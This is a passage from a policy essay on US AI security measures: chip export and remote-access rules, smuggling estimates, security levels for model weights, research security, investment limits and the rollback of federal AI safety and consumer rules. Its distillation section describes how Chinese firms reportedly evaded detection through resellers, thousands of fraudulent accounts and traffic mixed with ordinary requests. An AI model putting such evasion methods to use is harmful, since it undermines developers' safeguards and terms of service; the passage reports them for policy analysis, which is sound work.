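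The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. The interim final rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, following an executive order on the name.

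Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS will consider applications case by case.

The threshold is low. Dividing it by the H100's score gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 757 H100s stay below the limit and the 758th exceeds it. At eight chips to a server, that is 95 servers. Nvidia's newer B200 scores 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, so 334 are enough. The Diffusion Rule offers a check on the H100 score: it let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), and this works out at 1,699 H100s, almost exactly the 1,700 that Steptoe gives.

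A university group or a small company could do a lot with 757 H100s, but a frontier model developer could not compete with so few. The British company Nscale alone plans to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s. The threshold therefore affects anyone who wants to train a leading model, but not ordinary cloud customers.

Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that operate as one network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across several sites. The control also applies if an operator buys chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the control either, because the usual exemption for goods with little American content does not apply.

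Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements can be contested, which is unsurprising given BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014.

Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security, and the exemption also lets data centres keep a large and harmless part of their Chinese business. It will be difficult to check that a customer is running a recommendation system and not training a model.

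A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies even if the data centre receiving the chips has no Chinese customers. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules for governments that tolerate evasion.

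The rule also gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip ordered by a designer in a restricted country is not meant for AI data centres. Without this limit, a Chinese designer could have an equivalent chip made abroad.

BIS formally repealed most of the Biden-era Diffusion Rule, including its quotas and its control on model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which was part of the legal reach that had made the quotas possible.

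### Why American companies are exempt

Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is there, are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries as long as BIS receives monthly reports on the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one to buy the same chips.

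One security argument for exempting American companies from the licence requirement is that American authorities can demand records from an American parent and prosecute its managers, which is much harder with a company abroad. But the rule requires licences because of the risk in each country and then exempts buyers by nationality, so a Malaysian operator with strict controls needs a licence and an American one with lax controls does not.

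The exemption therefore puts much of the cost on companies in the five countries and on their lenders and customers. Nvidia loses some sales, but it can sell more chips to the American cloud companies that take over the business. In the model of relative gains, the exemption reduces c, the cost to the American AI sector, but leaves most of d, the cost to China, in place. Neither term includes Malaysia's loss, and a government that weighs only its own position and its rival's has no reason to count it, except that the affected countries might turn to China, as critics of the Diffusion Rule had feared.

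The remote-access control also applies to American companies, which need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold from a data centre in Singapore, for example. However, the control applies to exports and transfers abroad, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from elsewhere.

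The effects on trade were quick. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had frozen loans for related projects. Some of these disruptions may end once BIS begins to issue licences, but companies that have lost their financing may not be able to wait.

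### The chips China may buy

While the rules on third countries became stricter, the administration reopened direct sales to China. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to license the H20 again, within four months of restricting it, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and selling it would be a substantial departure from the administration's own strategy.

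BIS put the H200 policy into its regulations on 15 January 2026. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, while the B200 exceeds both limits, at 36,000 and 8,000.

The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test samples and confirm the chips' specifications. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

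Opponents of the sales had argued that every H200 made for China would use up memory and packaging capacity needed for Blackwell chips. The supply conditions address that objection by protecting American buyers, who might otherwise have faced longer waits. They do less to limit China, because half of American shipments of a popular chip is still a large number.

The policy is also, oddly, more lenient toward direct supply to China than toward supply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A company in China can have its application for H200s considered on the merits, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. One possible reason is that officials prefer the chips to go where they can count them.

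The change allowed exporters to apply for licences but did not guarantee sales, and BIS expected it to bring only about 100 more applications a year. The November 2026 rule lists no change to the January policy among its amendments, so exporters can apparently still apply. Some members of Congress, including Jim Banks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, wanted tighter controls and supported the GAIN AI Act, which would forbid exports of chips above 4,800 TPP until American demand had been met.

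Nvidia had lobbied for access to China, and its ally Sacks also wanted developers abroad to depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Because Nvidia's money and Sacks's convictions supported the same policy, it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone which mattered more. Trump still refused to let China have the B30A, a Blackwell chip, and the remote-access rule went ahead despite its cost to Nvidia.

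### Smuggling and Megaspeed

The remote-access rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline in The Information, her ties with Jensen Huang enabled more than $7 billion in sales to China.

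The affair probably affected the timing of the rule more than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described a rule officials had been working on for some time, and suggested it could help the department answer its critics.

Jensen Huang returned to his post on 23 November. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said he now believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported. According to Newsweek, he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Lawmakers indicated they would continue to investigate.

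Estimates of the scale of smuggling differ enormously. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated up to 12,500 chips a year from a simulation, which Steptoe thought might be far too low. Nanos and colleagues say restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Steptoe equated 320,000 H100s with 0.2 gigawatts, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2.4 million H100s. The number would be smaller for newer chips, which use more power each, or if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling.

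Some of the evidence comes from customs data. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

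The gap does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far above the price of an ordinary server, and the average rose sharply in 2026. This is good evidence that AI servers were reaching China through Southeast Asia in quantity. It is weaker evidence for the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which also depends on private sources and on data that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers. They believe the largest flow is re-exports from the United States.

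### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

In May 2025 Steptoe estimated that China had about a tenth of America's total computing power and that its best chip was four years behind. The controls surely account for part of that gap, but American companies have also spent much more on data centres, and China would have had less computing power than the United States even without the controls.

Forecasting what would happen if a control ended comes closer to measuring its effect. The Institute for Progress added up the processing performance of the chips available to each side and estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would reduce the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because it is uncertain how many H200s Chinese companies would buy and how widely developers will adopt 4-bit arithmetic. A B200 runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, while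 the H200 gains nothing because it has no 4-bit mode. The January policy caps shipments, so it should reduce the American advantage less than unrestricted exports would, as long as BIS can enforce the cap.

Computing power is only an input, so neither the tenfold gap nor the Institute's forecast is enough to estimate how many months Chinese AI has fallen behind. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to American ones in early 2025 despite the controls. Steptoe attributes this partly to smuggled chips, which makes the case ambiguous. The controls did not prevent DeepSeek from building a strong model, but DeepSeek may have needed chips that the controls were meant to keep from it.

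Over a longer period, the controls could help China by reserving its home market for domestic chipmakers. The essay from Fudan University argues that a complete cutoff could speed up the replacement of American chips, whereas limited sales of older models would keep competitors in a "long-term follower position" at a lower cost to the United States. Huang and Sacks have said something similar. A Chinese university has its own reasons to recommend more sales, but the mechanism is plausible, since a chipmaker with guaranteed customers can finance better products and persuade programmers to write software for them.

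Huang's argument assumes that Chinese chipmakers are limited more by demand than by production capacity. If they already sell every chip they can make, allowing H200 sales to China takes little business from them and adds to China's computing power. The controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory are meant to keep their output below demand. Unsold Chinese chips would support Huang's argument, while long waiting lists would count against it.

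## Protecting model weights, research and investment from rivals

Chip controls make it harder for a Chinese company to train a leading model, but a company that steals a finished model's weights can skip the training. A report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the way its layers of calculation fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

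A frontier model's weights are easier to defend because they take up terabytes, while the model's answers are short pieces of text. If the hardware around a model lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy a two-terabyte file. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

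### RAND's security levels

RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop. The lowest two deal with amateurs and with professional hackers looking for easy targets. The other three are much more demanding:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence |
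| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

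Developers and security specialists have since adopted the levels as a common measure. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of the companies, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The blog saw no details that would make the plans credible. A non-profit task force with members from the leading laboratories has started to turn the highest level, SL5, into a standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

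Under the draft, each system holding the weights would have to stay within one building, and large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. They also doubt that private companies can vet their employees thoroughly enough without government help.

The developer would pay almost all of these costs. It has a commercial reason to guard its weights but doesn't bear the full loss if a foreign government steals them, so it will probably buy less security than the country would want. A competitor that spends less on security can also release its models sooner. A separate RAND report on whether Washington should promote stronger security mentions competitive pressure as a problem for voluntary commitments.

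### What developers have promised and what the law requires

Most of the promises are voluntary. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one and listed information security among the usual elements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the main American developers' frameworks had been updated and expanded as legal deadlines approached but still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

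Outsiders have little evidence of how well developers protect their model weights in practice. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to foreign intelligence services. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but the episode shows how an outside supplier can weaken a developer's defences.

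Legal requirements are less specific than the RAND levels. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that house them. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which commits it to this protection throughout a model's life. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers the code alongside developers' own frameworks. Some American state safety laws also deal with the security of weights. The most direct federal control was an export classification that BIS never enforced.

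### The short life of classification 4E091

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created export-control classification number 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub, exporters would have needed a licence for any country, and BIS would have refused applications by default. An exception covered companies based in allied countries, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

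The threshold was high. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them running constantly at top speed would need

10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 10,000) ≈ 5.05 million seconds

or about 58 days. In practice they would take much longer, because chips rarely run at top speed. A company with 757 H100s, the most that a Chinese customer may now rent in a foreign data centre without triggering the licence requirement, would need more than two years.

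The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS deleted it in the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster confirmed, and stated there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

During the same period, officials and companies became much more worried about Chinese firms obtaining American models. The administration dropped 4E091 along with chip quotas that it disliked for other reasons, so the decision doesn't show that the government had stopped caring about weights. Dropping the classification also made little difference to theft, because thieves don't apply for export licences. It would mainly have limited where American developers could put their own models, for instance when they wanted to serve customers from a data centre abroad, so much of the burden would have fallen on them.

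The government also found that it could restrict models without a general classification. To restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter naming them. With a published threshold, developers at least know in advance which models need a licence. Letters let officials respond to a particular danger, but companies can't plan for them.

### Copying a model through its answers

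A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because they show the weaker model how to reach a result. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

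In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

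The evidence that these campaigns took place is fairly good. Anthropic traced some accounts to named researchers and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public plans. It is less clear how much the campaigns improved the Chinese models. DeepSeek's exchanges made up only about 1% of the total. Anthropic also used the case to argue for tighter chip controls, saying that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is.

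The US government went much further in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies and called distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

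In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of distilling a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both came out after mid-2025, so they could have helped only with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for others to use. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they make the lists weak evidence about how any particular model was built.

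The effects of making distillation harder are a better test of its importance. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models about three or four times its size. If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, other Chinese developers should soon fall behind too. However, the remote-access rule took effect in the same month, so its effects will be difficult to separate from those of the safeguards.

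### The government response to distillation

So far, the US government has mainly issued warnings and offered help. On 23 April 2026, the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that promised to share information with American companies and explore ways of holding foreign ones accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require officials to identify the companies responsible within 180 days, publish a list of them and vote on adding them to the Entity List. It would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets. In mid-November 2026, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. She defended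 this security rule on safety grounds, arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely.

The administration already had the power to put Chinese developers on the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing those firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. The risk of retaliation is a reason to avoid sanctions, and the administration evidently gave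 it some weight.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the bill defines extraction too broadly and relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. A company could then change what counts as a national-security offence by rewriting its terms. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

Much of the burden of a crackdown would fall on American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and asset freezes would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese models with published weights, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points out. Developers pay to detect distillation, and their honest customers may also suffer. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so a legitimate user flagged by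 mistake would get worse answers without any explanation.

Competition law is another obstacle. Developers could catch distillers more easily by telling one another about suspicious accounts, but their lawyers fear that this would look like collusion. A bill introduced in July 2026 would allow more sharing (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). Another bill, from October, would have the federal standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Both bills help American companies more than they burden them, which may explain why both parties support them.

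### Research security and visas

Some of the most valuable knowledge about AI is only in people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the five levels to techniques and design know-how, notes that a brief conversation can pass on an important idea. Governments therefore try to control who takes part in research, mostly through rules that cover science in general and not just AI.

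In the United States, a presidential memorandum of January 2021 required research agencies to standardise what funded scientists must disclose about foreign posts and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred members of "malign" foreign talent-recruitment programmes from federal research awards. In October 2025 the National Science Foundation began requiring security training from applicants. Universities pay for the training and the compliance staff, and a researcher who omits a required disclosure can lose a grant or a job.

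Limits on scientific collaboration with China have also grown. When the United States and China renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they confined it to basic research and left out critical technologies. In 2025 the US House voted to deny federal money to scientists who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions. Universities protested, and Congress left the provision out of the final defence act.

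In April 2025, the nuclear weapons laboratories had to start barring citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their non-public areas unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. Senators who wanted tighter rules had counted about 40,000 foreign citizens with access to the national laboratories in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The April rule affected only some of these people, because the count covered all the national laboratories and the rule applied only to the weapons laboratories.

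Visa policy has been less consistent. A May 2020 proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and the State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas within four months. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or in critical fields. About two weeks later, President Trump agreed to welcome Chinese students as part of a trade truce, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then in the country. Such a quick reversal, made as part of a trade deal, is hard to explain by security concerns alone.

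### Wrongful cases and lost talent

The best evidence on the harms of research security comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to catch economic spies, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese ties. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the roughly 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage. By December 2021, courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, though some cases were still open.

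Several prosecutions failed. The government dropped its charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after arresting him. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, but he had already lost his job. Many other scientists who came under scrutiny never went to court. The journal Science reported in 2023 that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had questioned universities about 246 scientists over undisclosed foreign ties, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs.

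Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving stay. But the researchers also found from publication records that more scientists of Chinese descent had been moving from American institutions to Chinese ones.

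In the model of relative gains, this would be a serious problem for research security. Blocking a chip sale keeps that chip out of China, but a research security rule that drives a scientist out of the United States may lead the scientist to work there. The rule would then help the rival, making d negative, and American universities and laboratories would lose the scientist's work. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit of protecting secrets is unknown, because successful prevention is hard to observe.

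### Investment in Chinese AI

The United States has long screened incoming foreign investment. Since 2 January 2025 it has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI, under a Treasury rule based on a 2023 order by President Biden. The rule bans investment in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold for 4E091, and in Chinese developers of AI systems meant for military use or mass surveillance. Investors must notify the Treasury about deals involving other models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, but may go ahead with them. Most purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt.

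The Treasury was concerned more about the advice, contacts and reputation that come with an American investor than about the money, which China has in large amounts. Chinese start-ups can replace the money more easily than the contacts. American venture capital firms bear the direct cost, because they lose potential returns and have to investigate how a start-up trained its models. The Trump administration kept this Biden-era control, and Congress strengthened it. The defence act of December 2025 put the restrictions into law and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations. A later president will therefore find the restrictions harder to remove than 4E091.

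### Bans on Chinese AI in government

DeepSeek's sudden popularity in January 2025 led many governments to ban it from official devices. Texas acted within days, followed by New York and Virginia, and in February Australia ordered all federal agencies to remove it. The American defence act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. These are security rules because they protect official data and target a product for its origin.

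Bans on government use of Chinese AI models cost American companies little and may bring some of them business, so few domestic firms have a reason to oppose them. Government employees lose a cheap tool, and contractors have to check what their software contains, which can be difficult because a supplier may have built its product on a Chinese model with published weights. Such a model may have hidden faults or political bias even when it runs on an American server. IAPS wanted Congress to bar federal agencies from using models made by companies found to have distilled American ones, even indirectly. A contractor would then have to know how the model inside its product was trained, which the developer may never have disclosed.

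## Testing duties and consumer protections that were dropped, delayed or blocked

Unlike a ban on DeepSeek in government offices, safety rules place a burden on American AI companies. By the end of 2024 the federal government had a few such rules. Most bound government agencies or explained how older laws applied to AI, and only one imposed a general duty on the developers of the most powerful models.

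### What bound companies at the end of 2024

Under Executive Order 14110, a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the weights and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters to the department. These duties were compulsory because President Biden imposed them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. But the order did not require developers to run any tests, and it gave officials no power to stop a release. Few if any models available by the end of 2024 had used that much computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it.

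Consumer protection came mostly from older statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work, had explained that employers could be liable if their hiring software screened out disabled people or disadvantaged one race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had issued guidance for lenders and employers who buy algorithmic scores of workers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, had sued companies over AI products and reached binding settlements.

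| Measure | Who had to comply | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models and clusters | Their developers and owners | Yes |
| Testing agreements of August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute | OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| Safeguards for the government's own uses of AI | Federal agencies | Yes, but not on companies |
| EEOC and CFPB guidance | Employers and lenders | Only the older laws that it explained |
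| FTC settlements | The companies named in each | Yes |

### Why Trump revoked the order

President Trump ended the reporting duty on 20 January 2025 by revoking Biden's order. The clearest reasons are in the Republican platform of July 2024, which promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That passage did not mention China. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order in which he made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and told officials to undo any part of Biden's programme that conflicted with that aim.

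Rivalry looks more like a justification than a cause, since the promise came before the talk of dominance. The reporting duty's low cost also supports this reading. In the model of relative gains, a rule with a public benefit of 3 and a domestic cost of 0.1 stays worthwhile until λ reaches 29. A government worried about China even had a reason to keep the duty, because officials could learn from the reports how well developers were guarding their weights.

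In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI with a shorter set. The new rules still required agencies to test and monitor systems used for important decisions about people.

### The retreat at the consumer and civil-rights agencies

The EEOC removed its guidance on hiring software from its website within days of the revocation. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, saying it wanted to reduce the burden of compliance. They included one from October 2024 on background reports and algorithmic scores for workers.

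A change in civil-rights policy probably mattered more for AI. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it to. The doctrine is especially useful against software, because there is seldom evidence that anyone intended a program to reject, say, older applicants. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to such cases, arguing that the doctrine undermined merit and equal treatment. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September to close pending charges based only on disparate impact, and in November the CFPB proposed to stop recognising the doctrine in lending.

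Rivalry with China played no visible part in these decisions, but it played an indirect part in the FTC's reversal on Rytr. The company's writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews with no basis in fact, and a 2024 settlement had barred it from selling a review-writing service. The FTC set the settlement aside in December 2025, citing the administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to look for old cases that burdened innovation. The plan's full title begins "Winning the Race", though a review-writing tool has very little bearing on competition with China.

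The FTC still acted on some consumer harms, ordering seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. The statutes behind the withdrawn guidance also remain in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed job applicants over 40 to proceed together against Workday, whose screening software they blame for their rejections. The loosening was therefore mainly in enforcement. Weaker enforcement still matters a great deal to applicants who never learn that software rejected them, because only an agency is likely to investigate.

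### The attempt to stop the states

Congress had passed no general AI law, so many of the new safety rules came from the states. The administration and its allies in Congress turned to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, reports that large technology companies backed the moratorium, arguing that fragmented rules would hinder innovation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed and even the moratorium's main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, voted against it once it was certain to fail. Supporters tried and failed to revive it in the annual defence bill that autumn.

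Trump made the argument about China himself in November 2025, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". On 11 December he signed an order against state AI laws that described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, so this one relied on pressure:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.
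- The Commerce Department had to list burdensome state laws, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress, which was to leave child-safety laws alone.

Officials invoked rivalry more explicitly in the order than anywhere else in the deregulation campaign. But the order named only one state law, Colorado's, and the complaint about it concerned ideology. According to the order, the law's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false answers.

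### Colorado and Minnesota

A law Colorado passed in May 2024 required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies using such systems would have had to tell people about them and assess their effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but said publicly that he was concerned about its effect on innovation, and he asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They postponed its start date from February to June 2026.

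In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities while allowing them to discriminate to increase diversity. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which relies mainly on notices and explanations for the people affected.

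The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended because of the litigation. The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October. Federal officials kept attacking the old law after Colorado repealed it, using it as an example in a proposal they published in July, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

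Federal pressure may have hastened the repeal, but it cannot fully explain it, because Governor Polis and local businesses had wanted changes from the start. Rivalry with China seems to have played no part. Polis was worried about innovation in the state, and the Justice Department's case was about discrimination.

The Minnesota case has even less apparent connection to China. The state banned "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026. xAI sued on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the court refused to block the law. The judge relied mainly on the absence of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay of about three months after the law passed, according to AI Challenge Watch's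 *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, so the constitutional question is still open.

### The House draft of June 2026

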